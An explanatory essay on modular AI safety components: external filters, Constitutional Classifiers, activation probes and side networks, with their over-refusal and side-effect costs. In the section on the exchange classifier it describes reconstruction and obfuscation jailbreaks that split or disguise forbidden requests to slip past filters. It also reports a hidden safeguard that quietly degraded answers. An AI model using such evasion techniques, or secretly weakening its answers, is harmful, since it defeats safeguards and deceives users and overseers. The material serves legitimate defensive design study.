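# Can safety components be changed without altering the base model? Separation of concerns in modular AI systems

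## The software principle and what it means for a learned model

Separation of concerns is the software design principle of dividing a complicated system into parts that each deal with one matter, so that someone can understand, test or replace one part while leaving the others alone. Large programs depend on it heavily. For example, a printer manufacturer can rewrite the code that drives its printers without anyone having to rewrite the word processors that print through it.

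Companies that run large language models (programs that have learned from examples to produce text) would like the same convenience for safety. Here, a base model is any trained model to which they attach a safety component, whether or not its developer has already tuned it to follow instructions. A safety component is a separately stored part meant to prevent harmful output. It may be a filter on the text going in and out, a small network that reads the model's internal state, a vector added to that state, an adapter holding extra weights, or a removable module. Training a large model is expensive and rules about harmful content change often, so it would be useful to revise the component alone. The obstacle is side effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour. A stricter filter for questions about poisons, for example, might also block a gardener who asks about foxgloves.

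### Replaceable parts and fixed interfaces

The phrase "separation of concerns" goes back to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *On the role of scientific thought* (1974) that intelligent thinking means studying one aspect of a subject in isolation while remembering that it is only one aspect. For example, a program must be correct and should be efficient, and a programmer does better to consider the two on separate days. Dijkstra granted that the separation might be "not perfectly possible" but still thought it was the only available technique for ordering one's thoughts.

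In a May 1976 talk, Dijkstra applied the idea to program modules by analogy with mathematical proof. Suppose piece A of a proof derives a theorem from a lemma, and piece B proves the lemma. A mathematician who finds a shorter proof of the lemma can substitute it for B without changing A, because A relies only on what the lemma states, not on its proof. The software counterpart of the lemma is the interface, which states what a module accepts and returns.

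Four years earlier, Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, had compared two ways of cutting up a small program that makes indexes. The program takes lines of text and lists every rotation of every line in alphabetical order, so that "safety comes first" also appears as "comes first safety" and "first safety comes". One design followed the flowchart, with a module for each step. The modules shared one storage format, with characters packed four to a machine word, and a programmer who wanted to change the packing had to change every module. In the other design a line-storage module kept the format to itself, and the rest of the program could obtain a character only by calling a function with three numbers: the line, the word and the position in the word. In a present-day language, two interchangeable versions of that function might read:

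```
# Version 1: each line is a list of words
def char(line, word, pos):
    return lines[line][word][pos]

# Version 2: one long string, plus a table of where each word starts
def char(line, word, pos):
    return text[start[line][word] + pos]
```

Code that calls `char` receives the same character from either version, so a programmer can exchange one for the other without changing the rest of the program. Parnas called the criterion information hiding. Each module hides a design decision from the others, ideally one that is likely to change. He also made a point that is important for neural networks, which is that the two designs could yield the same program once assembled for the machine. The modularity is in the form that people read and edit, where the two designs differ.

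An incomplete interface gives little protection. Dijkstra said in his talk that one short loop of instructions blew a fuse on the original IBM 650 computer, and the manual did not mention it. Programmers and hardware engineers could blame each other, and nobody could prove either side wrong, because nobody had settled what the machine was supposed to do. He also said that if component B takes in strings from component A without establishing whether they are legal inputs, A and B should be counted as a single part.

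Programmers use the related term "orthogonal" for a design in which each operation changes one thing and has no side effects. Linuxtopia's *Unix Programming* gives the example of a computer monitor, on which the brightness control does not affect the contrast. If turning up the brightness also shifted the colours, the user would have to correct them after every adjustment.

### Concerns that cut across modules

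Software engineers use the term "cross-cutting concerns" for tasks that do not fit inside any one module. For example, a bank that wants a record of every transfer needs logging code wherever its program moves money, and permission checks have to run in just as many places.

*Aspect-Oriented Programming* (Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues, 1997) is the standard analysis of this idea. It distinguishes a component, which a programmer can enclose cleanly in one procedure or object, from an aspect, which a programmer cannot. Its main example is software for reading printed text. A clean version of one part took 768 lines but used memory badly. The version that used memory well took 35,213 lines because the programmers had to merge steps from different modules, and even a small change then required them to mentally separate those steps and recombine them. Failure handling is another example, since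 adding it to a simple prototype tends to require many small changes throughout the program. The paper proposes writing the aspect separately and using a tool to weave it into the rest of the code.

Weaving also creates a danger, because the woven-in code can change what happens in any module. *Harmless Advice* (Dantas and Walker, 2006) presents a programming language that prevents this. In this language, the main program has a high protection level, and "advice", the attached code that runs when the main program reaches a chosen point, has a low one. Data may flow only from high to low, so the advice can inspect what the main program is doing but cannot pass data back to it. A checker enforces this rule before the program runs, and Dantas and Walker proved that advice which passes the check cannot influence the final value that the main program computes. The advice can still write logs,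 slow the program down or stop it. When they rewrote a set of security policies from an earlier thesis in this language, all but one met the condition. Ordinary software therefore provides a precedent for a safety component that provably leaves every result unchanged, provided that it can only watch and halt the program.

Safety in a language model is only partly a cross-cutting concern. Withholding a harmful reply is easy to put in one place, but recognising that it is harmful takes much of the same knowledge of chemistry, medicine, law and human motives as writing it did, and the model uses that knowledge everywhere. Writers on the subject tend to want safety components that are separate but still cover the whole system. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for a safety layer that engineers can update independently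 of the robot's other software. It also holds that neither safety inside the model nor an add-on with a single perspective is enough, since the risks lie in the robot's actions, its decisions and its dealings with people. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a review of 60 studies, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) treat safety and security as interdependent: a break-in can set off unsafe behaviour, and a weak safety mechanism can give an attacker a way in. These are arguments about design, not measurements, but they are consistent with the idea that judging harm cuts across the whole system even if blocking happens in one place.

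### What a learned model consists of

A language model is a neural network. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and define its computation. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of weights, applies some other simple operations and passes the results to the next layer. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same.

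After the last layer the model gives each possible next token a score, its logit. A standard formula turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During training, developers give the model many examples and adjust its weights each time to make the right token a little more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests. Freezing the weights means leaving them fixed while training something else.

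Training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error, without a designer assigning a function to each one. The same weight may therefore help the model do arithmetic, write French and refuse to explain how to pick a lock. A toy model with two weights shows the consequence. It multiplies each weight by one input number and adds the results. If the weights are 2 and 1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both give 2. Suppose a developer wants the first answer to be 3 and raises the first weight from 2 to 3. The second answer then rises to 2.6. The developer can bring it back to 2 by lowering the second weight to 0.25, but then the input (0, 1), which used to give 1, gives 0.25. A real model has far more weights, and so more room for such compensation, but it also has vastly more inputs to protect.

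*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes seven projects with companies in which engineers found it hard to isolate a specific functional area in a trained network and could do so only with approximate methods. The paper also attributes the major advances in computer vision and speech recognition to replacing modular pipelines with large networks that learned the whole task from end to end. Today's language models came later, but they involve the same trade, in which developers give up separate modules and get better performance by letting training decide how to divide the work.

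Parnas's remark about the assembled program is especially relevant here. Programmers can safely change an ordinary program by editing its source code, even though the version that runs may be a tangle. Developers of a neural network have the training data and the training code, but no readable version of the model with its functions in separate modules. They can edit the model directly or attach something to it.

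### Changing anything changes everything

The best-known statement of the difficulty is in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper on the long-term costs of maintaining learned systems. "Technical debt" is the engineers' term for work that a quick solution leaves for later. The paper describes a model that makes predictions from input features $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If the distribution of $x_1$ changes, the importance, weights or use of all the other features may change too. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to learning settings, data selection and essentially every other adjustment.

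Training chooses a model's weights jointly. Take a model that estimates house prices from floor area and number of rooms. If someone removes the number of rooms and retrains the model, the weight on floor area will grow, because large houses tend to have many rooms and its weight now has to reflect the effect of both.

Sculley and colleagues argued from experience and reported no experiment. Their claim that entanglement makes it "impossible" to isolate improvements is stronger than their example, in which the other weights *may* change. More importantly, the example concerns a model that goes on learning, either through complete retraining or through continuous updates. A frozen base model does neither, so attaching a filter to it cannot shift its weights. The original CACE principle therefore applies most directly to safety that developers train into the same weights as everything else.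 For separately stored components, two other patterns in the paper matter more.

A correction cascade can arise when a team has a model $m_a$ that solves problem A and needs to solve a slightly different problem A′. The quick way is to train a second model that takes the output of $m_a$ and learns a small correction. Suppose $m_a$ always overestimates by 5, and the correction subtracts 5. If someone later fixes $m_a$, the system's output will be 5 too low. Stacking several corrections can lead to what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any single part more accurate makes the whole system worse.

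Many safety components are corrections in this sense, because the base model solves "answer the request" and the component adjusts the result to "answer it safely". If a component pushes hard towards refusal because the old base model was easily fooled by requests dressed up as fiction, it may make a better base model refuse ordinary short stories. Sculley and colleagues offered two remedies. A team can teach $m_a$ to tell the cases apart, or it can build a separate model for A′. Applied to safety, the first remedy eliminates the separate component, and the second gives up most of the savings.

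The other pattern is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. When they change the model, they can break this system without knowing it exists. Even a repair can cause damage, because a system that learned from a consistently wrong input signal will have adapted to the error, and correcting the signal without notice will disrupt it. Restricting access helps, and so does keeping a frozen, versioned copy of the signal until someone has checked the new one, although the system then runs on an old version for a while. Tukur and colleagues count undeclared consumers among the debts that put the trustworthiness of a whole system at risk. A safety team can tell the model's maintainers in the same company that it depends on the model, but the publisher of a freely downloadable model cannot know who has attached what to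 it.

### Three directions of dependence

"Modular safety" involves three questions, and a design can do well on one and badly on another.

Does changing the safety component alter the base model? A developer can make sure that the stored model does not change, by keeping its weights in their own file and never writing to that file. This is a real advantage, since removing the component then brings the original back. But frozen weights do not imply unchanged behaviour of the system. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) has a notation that makes the point plain. The model $M$ produces an output $y$ from an input $x$, a guardrail $G$ filters or modifies it, and the user receives

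$$y' = G(M(y \mid x)).$$

Replacing $G$ may change what the user receives for the same $x$, even though $M$ is unchanged. For example, a new filter that wrongly blocks 20 of every 1,000 harmless requests leaves those 20 unanswered without changing any of the model's weights. Components that act inside the model also change its computation. Adding a vector to the activations in one layer changes what every later layer computes, even with all the weights frozen.

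Changing the base model can stop a safety component from working even if the component's own file stays the same. For example, a probe is a small classifier that computes a harmfulness score from the base model's activations. Its developers fitted it to the activations of one model, and nobody specified what those activations must look like. Fine-tuning may move the relevant information elsewhere, and the probe will keep producing scores without any error message. By Dijkstra's rule about unchecked inputs, the base model and the probe are therefore one part, even if they are stored in separate files. A filter that checks the finished text has a more stable interface, because the output is still in English after an update, but a new model may phrase harmful things in ways that the filter's training examples did not include.

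Safety components may alter each other. The language in *Harmless Advice* keeps attached pieces of code apart by giving each its own protection domain, but learned components have no such guarantee. A vector added to the activations may disturb a probe that reads them one layer later. Sculley and colleagues described a subtler case, in which improving one model in a system that combines several can make the system less accurate, if that model's remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

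Safety functions can also interfere with one another inside a single component. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, found this interference in guard models that cover many kinds of threat, because each kind needs its own boundary between acceptable and unacceptable and a single model has trouble maintaining them all. Their alternative routes each conversation to a specialised guard, and it detected specific threats better than strong existing guard models. This result favours modularity among safety functions, although all the guards then depend on a new component, the router.

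### Grades of preservation

Developers who report that a safety component "preserves" the base model may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

| Grade | What it promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact preservation | On inputs where the component does not act, the system computes exactly what the base model would. | A filter lets a request for a bread recipe through, and the reply is the base model's own, word for word. |
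| Approximate preservation | On inputs the component should leave alone, the output distribution stays within a stated distance of the base model's. | For the same request, the probability of "flour" as the next word slips from 0.62 to 0.61. |
| Average preservation | Benchmark averages stay the same, though individual answers may change. | The system answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly before and after, but not the same 800. |

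Exact preservation covers only inputs where the component *does not* act, which may be far fewer than the inputs where it *should not* act. A filter that blocks every request, including the gardener's question about foxgloves, satisfies it fully. Much therefore depends on the gate (the rule or classifier that decides when the component acts) and on how much over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests) it causes.

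For approximate preservation, researchers commonly measure the distance with the KL divergence. If the base model gives the possible next tokens probabilities $p_i$ and the altered system gives them $q_i$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. If there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037. A divergence is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers one token or a whole reply, because the per-token values add up, and an average of 0.001 per token becomes 0.5 over 500 tokens. Even a small divergence can lead to a different answer. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a slight shift can change which one is more likely, and all the text that follows may then be different.

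Average preservation is the weakest of these promises and the easiest to check. In the example from the table, 50 questions may have gone from right to wrong while 50 others went from wrong to right. If the new errors are on scattered trivia, few users will notice, but if most of them concern drug doses, the unchanged average hides a serious fault. Sculley and colleagues recommended measuring a changed system slice by slice for this kind of reason.

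## Filters that sit outside the model

A filter is a separate classifier that reads what a user sends, or what the base model writes, and can block it. Llama Guard, an early example that Meta released in 2023, is a language model that labels both users' messages and a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. Because a filter works on text and doesn't read or change the base model's weights or activations, it is the safety component closest to a replaceable software module.

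### What replacing a filter can change

Let $x$ be the conversation up to the user's latest message, $M(x)$ the base model's answer and $r$ a standard refusal. The input filter $I$ gives 1 if it fires on $x$ and 0 if it does not, and the output filter $O$ does the same for the answer. The filtered system is then

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } I(x) = 0 \text{ and } O(M(x)) = 0, \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

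Suppose a developer replaces the filters with $I'$ and $O'$, producing a new system $F'$. If the old and new filters both let a conversation through, $F(x)$ and $F'(x)$ both equal $M(x)$. If both block it, the user gets $r$ either way. However the filters work internally, the reply can differ only when one set blocks the conversation and the other does not. For example, if the old filters block 30 of 10,000 conversations, the new ones block 40, and 25 conversations are on both lists, the replacement lets through 5 that were blocked before and blocks 15 that were not. The other 9,980 get exactly the same reply as before.

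The comparison has to use the same random draw of tokens for both systems. With separate draws, the argument still shows that the replacement changes the probability of any particular reply to $x$ by at most the probability that the two sets of filters disagree. A developer can look for the affected conversations by running both sets over stored text. This doesn't work for a message that the old input filter blocked, because the base model never wrote an answer for the new output filter to read.

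In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic began selling a system very close to this function. It released one underlying model both as Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model, and as Claude Mythos 5, which has the safeguards lifted in some areas for approved customers. When a Fable 5 classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so $r$ is a weaker model's reply rather than a refusal. Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and that performance in those sessions was "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5. On cybersecurity tasks, where the classifiers do fire, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Both results are what the formula predicts. The company also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and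 chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones, which is easy when each filter is a separate part.

One safeguard in the same release targeted the development of advanced language models by making the model's answers less effective instead of blocking requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users could not tell whether a poor answer was the base model's best attempt, whereas open blocking would at least have let them see which answers were affected. Within days, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now fall back openly to Opus 4.8.

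### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in some field. Training starts from a "constitution", which lists in plain English what to block and what to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A model never trained to refuse then writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers automatically translate, reword and disguise these examples, then train a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. To change the policy, they edit the lists and repeat the process.

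The output filter has to score an answer while the base model is still writing it, because users expect to see words appear straight away. After each token $t$, it computes $s_t$, an estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token where $s_t$ exceeds a threshold, so a blocked user may see the start of an answer and then nothing, instead of the clean refusal in the formula. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 of the cut-off answers already contained harmful information.

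The filters worked best when the researchers started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that had received only its initial training. Versions with safety training did worse. Sharma and colleagues suggest this is probably because those versions had already learned a definition of harm. For example, such a model might treat every discussion of explosives as forbidden when the constitution covered only chemical weapons.

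Paid testers attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 estimated hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The researchers then built a second version with a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds. On 5,000 conversations from the site, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a sampling error of 0.17 points either way. It also blocked over 95% of a set of automatically constructed jailbreak attempts, whereas the model alone refused 14%. The results from human testers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, and the second version covered only chemical weapons.

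The extra refusals were also uneven. The second version wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for specialists. On 1,000 chemistry conversations with real users, the base model refused 3.6% and the filters blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is a small filter's limited knowledge of chemistry.

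Sharma and colleagues estimated from token prices that the filters added 23.7% to computing costs, but they did not measure this on working servers. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and outputs 607, because conversations often include long documents. Both filters were the same size, so the input filter accounted for about 97% of the added cost.

### One filter for the whole exchange

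A year later Anthropic replaced the pair of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past them, because each filter checked only half of a conversation that was harmful only as a whole. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asks the model to assemble and answer it, so the input filter receives what looks like ordinary code. In an obfuscation attack, the user tells the model to reply in code words, for example by calling chemical reagents food flavourings, so the output filter receives something like a recipe.

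These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers were still concerned, because the large gap between the two attacks suggested that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, a single filter $E(x, y)$ that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The argument about replacement still applies, with $E$ in place of $I$ and $O$. In tests with human attackers, the old pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate. Two failures are too few to give a precise ratio, and the filters were also used with different base models. The new filter took about 50% more compute to run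 because the larger classifier had to read the answers too.

A cascade reduced the amount of computation needed. A classifier that uses little computation reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computing time, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. The first cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, and the final version sends 5.5%. The first stage in the final version is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations the base model has already produced.

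| System | Compute, relative to the old pair | Serious failures per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system thus uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. If the old pair added roughly a quarter to the compute needed to run the base model, as in 2025, the new system adds about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of production traffic and contrast it with the 0.38% of 2025. But in their own table, their rebuilt version of the old pair had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came from better training or calibration, not from the new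 design. The probe version also refused slightly more often than the two systems before it.

Much of the saving in computation comes from making the filter less independent of the base model. For a medium-sized open model, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But the system's probe works only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a new base model would need a new probe. The second stage reads only text, so it could stay in use, but the final verdict is a weighted average in which the probe's score counts for 55%. The probe reads activations without changing them, so the base model's answers stay exactly the same unless the system blocks them. Anthropic has kept this approach. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the release of Claude Opus 5, describes a probe that reads the model's activations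 on every request and passes on whatever it flags.

### Small error rates in long tasks

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, and for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day it is. An agent, which is a model that works through a long task in many steps, meets the filter again at every step. If the filter wrongly blocks each step with probability $q$, independently of the others, and one block stops the task, then the probability that a harmless task of $n$ steps fails is

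$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 50, this is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%. The filter wrongly stops about one task in twenty, even though it allows 99.9% of harmless steps. At 500 steps, the share rises to 39%. To keep it below 1% at 50 steps, the developer would need a false-block rate of about 0.02% per step.

| False blocks per step | 50-step tasks stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.5% |
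| 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.38% | 17.3% |

The first and last rows use the two published refusal rates only as an illustration. Those rates are per conversation or query, not per step of an agent task, and some of the refusals may have been correct.

The uneven results on chemistry questions also make independence a poor assumption. Suppose all the false blocks fall on the 1% of tasks that involve chemistry. The same average of 0.1% then means a 10% chance of a block at each step of those tasks, and 99.5% of them fail, while the other 99% of tasks run without interruption. Only about 1% of all tasks stop, which looks much better than 4.9%, but the service is useless to chemists. A developer therefore needs to count both blocked messages and blocked tasks, separately for each field.

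If another model takes over after a block, as with Fable 5, the agent may be able to continue, though with a less capable model for that step. The software around the agent has to allow for this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for developers, explains that a refusal arrives as a successful response with a special label, not as an error. A program that checks only for errors could mistake the fragment it receives for a finished answer.

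### Later turns, delay and training data

The replacement argument covers one reply to a given conversation $x$. It does not guarantee that the next $x$ will be the same. If a new filter blocks the third message of a conversation, the user will probably rephrase it or give up, and the base model's fourth answer will respond to a different history, even though the model itself is unchanged. Some systems require the history to change. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered a block, or clear the history, before going on. An earlier version of the instructions warned that the refusals would otherwise continue. A single false block can therefore make a user lose the whole context of a long conversation.

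Filters also take time. If the system holds back each piece of text until the filter has scored it, the answer arrives more slowly. The delay doesn't change the text, but it may cause an agent with a time limit to abandon a step. If the system sends text first and checks it afterwards, some harmful text reaches the user. In the 2025 tests, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a mistake in the delivery software, which let users receive up to 128 tokens after the filter had triggered. A test of the filter alone would have missed this fault, because the filter had worked correctly.

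A filter can also have a slower side effect if a developer trains the next base model on stored conversations from the filtered system. If the filter wrongly blocked a gardener's question about foxgloves, the transcript contains a refusal instead of an answer, and the new model may learn to refuse such questions itself. Removing the filter would then no longer restore the answers. Sculley and colleagues would call the training process an undeclared consumer of the filter's output.

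Developers can keep filters and the base model separate by choosing their training data carefully. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days but says in its launch announcement that it will not train new Claude models on it. Outside contractors, not users, supplied the harmless examples for the 2025 filters. But filters sometimes learn from each other. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on a larger classifier's scores, which could pass on that classifier's mistakes. Labels from their usual synthetic data worked about equally well.

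### Quick repairs and intact knowledge

The practical case for outside filters rests largely on how quickly developers can change them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension, with a new classifier that blocked a known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic next relaxed its biology safeguards, which it had deliberately set to block almost all biology questions at launch so that people in other fields could start using the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, over several weeks, the company worked only on the classifier, rewriting its constitution with the help of experts, making new training data and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

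Fewer fallbacks don't prove that a filter is better, since a filter that never fires has none. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but the 85% figure doesn't measure this. Quick repairs can also increase false alarms for a while. When the company apologised for its hidden safeguard, it warned Fortune that users might see more of them as it adapted its classifiers to new threats. False alarms have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

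The other advantage is that filters can be tested separately. A team can run a proposed filter over a fixed collection of conversations and examine every changed verdict before deploying it. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping tests for each type of jailbreak, because a new filter can be better on average yet much weaker against one type. They also point out that their filters require no change to how the base model is fine-tuned, so different teams can work on the filters and the model.

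Even so, the right setting for a filter depends on the model behind it. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, which followed in September 2026, because the model had become more capable in that field. The company accepted that the classifiers would therefore block some harmless requests. A helpful answer about a software flaw is more dangerous from a model that can find and exploit the flaw on its own. The same filter would still work after such an upgrade, but its threshold might no longer be appropriate.

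The main objection to outside filters is that they leave the model's knowledge intact. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model. Anyone who gets past the filter can therefore use the model's full capability. Someone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter, so it offers little protection once a developer publishes the weights for download.

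Training a model to refuse, like adding filters, leaves much of its dangerous knowledge in place. In the 2025 tests, 86% of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded against the base model, which had such training, compared with less than 5% once filters were added. Sharma and colleagues note that attempts to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model often leave some of it behind, and that removing it from the training data in advance makes later policy changes difficult. Some users also have good reasons to need that knowledge. People who defend hospitals and power grids against intrusion want a model with knowledge of attacks, and Anthropic can give them Mythos 5 only because the filters left that knowledge intact. This is a strong argument for keeping the safety component outside the model when a company runs the model on its own servers and controls who has access, but not when someone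 else holds the weights.

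## Side networks that read the model's activations

The probe in Anthropic's latest filter system is a small example of a side network, a separately stored network that runs next to the base model and takes the model's activations as input but passes nothing back. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at Apple applied this design to safety in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper accepted by a workshop at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. They wanted to keep the main advantage of an outside filter, that developers can revise it without retraining the base model, but avoid running a second large model that reads everything again. Besides filtering, they used a side network to change the wording of the reply.

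### Reading without writing

A language model computes its activations one layer at a time. If `h` stands for the base model's activations and `s` for those of the side network, the arrangement in simplified code is:

```
for base_layer, side_layer in zip(base_layers, side_layers):
    h = base_layer(h)       # never uses s
    s = side_layer(s, h)    # reads h
```

The code never passes `s` to the base model, so a developer can retrain or delete every `side_layer` without changing `h`. This guarantee comes from how the networks are connected, so it holds whatever the side network has learned. Dantas and Walker's programming language imposes a similar rule on attached code.

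The design comes from *Side-Tuning*, in which Zhang, Sax and colleagues (2019) were trying to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills while it learns new ones. They froze a base network $B$, trained a small side network $S$ for each new task and blended the two outputs:

$$R(x) = \alpha B(x) + (1 - \alpha) S(x).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the system uses only the base network, and with $\alpha = 0$ only the side network. In one experiment the system learned twelve image tasks in a row, such as finding edges and estimating which way surfaces face. Its error on the earlier tasks stayed flat, as expected, since nothing those tasks depended on had changed. Methods that kept updating a single network either got worse at old tasks or had growing trouble with new ones. But the side-network system was told in advance which task it was doing, so it could pick the matching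 side network. Users don't label their requests as harmful or harmless, so a safety component has to classify them itself.

Zhang and colleagues joined the two networks only at the end. Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022) found that this worked poorly for language models, and in *LST* (short for "ladder side-tuning") they connected the side network to the base model at every layer. The input to side layer $i$ is

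$$\mu_i h_i + (1 - \mu_i) s_{i-1},$$

where $h_i$ is a compressed copy of the base model's activations, $s_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous side layer, and $\mu_i$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Sung and colleagues did this to save memory. Training normally sends error signals backwards through the network to the weights it adjusts, and the computer has to store a great deal of data for this. If all the adjustable weights are in the side network, the signals never have to pass through the base model. Ladder side-tuning used 69% less training memory than fine-tuning the whole model, compared with a saving of 26% for methods that insert small trainable parts inside it. The isolation that makes the design attractive for safety was a by-product.

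### Judging text from the base model's activations

The first component that Krishna and colleagues built is a classifier,

$$\hat{s} = S_\phi\big(h_\theta(x, \hat{y})\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the base model's frozen weights, $h_\theta(x, \hat{y})$ for its activations on the request $x$ and its own answer $\hat{y}$, and $\phi$ for the side network's weights. The output $\hat{s}$ estimates whether the exchange is safe. Changing $\phi$ can change $\hat{s}$ but not the activations. If the system uses $\hat{s}$ only to block answers, the base model's behavior is preserved exactly, as it is with an outside filter.

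They compared three versions on Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The simplest is a linear probe on one layer. The second is a stack of small layers, one for each layer of the base model, that compress the activations to 32 numbers. The third is a ladder network, a 25-million-weight miniature of the base model that is one-sixteenth as wide and connected to it at every layer.

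They also trained two separate filters for comparison. One is the same miniature without the connections, and the other is a copy of the 7B model fine-tuned as a classifier with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Fine-tuning changes the copy's activations, so it has to process the whole conversation again, which doubles the computation.

The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful item a higher harm score than a random harmless one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

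| Classifier | Extra compute | Hate speech (ToxiGen) | Unsafe requests (AEGIS2.0) | Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | Errors in summaries (Summedits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 25M model | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | close to 0 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Stack of small layers | 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Ladder network | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
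| Separate 7B model | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The separate 25M model and the ladder network are about the same size, so the difference in their performance comes mainly from access to the base model's activations. The difference is largest for detecting errors in summaries, where the classifier has to compare a summary with a document. A tiny model has trouble understanding the document, but the base model has already done most of the processing needed, and even a linear probe can use the resulting activations.

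The comparison with the separate 7B model is less certain. Krishna and colleagues were surprised that it did no better than the 25M model on unsafe requests, and acknowledged that they may not have found the best way to train it. The ToxiGen test set has only 452 statements, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.98 is too small to rank the models. Training was also less stable on two other families of base model, Mistral and Gemma. For these, the researchers ran each experiment three times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

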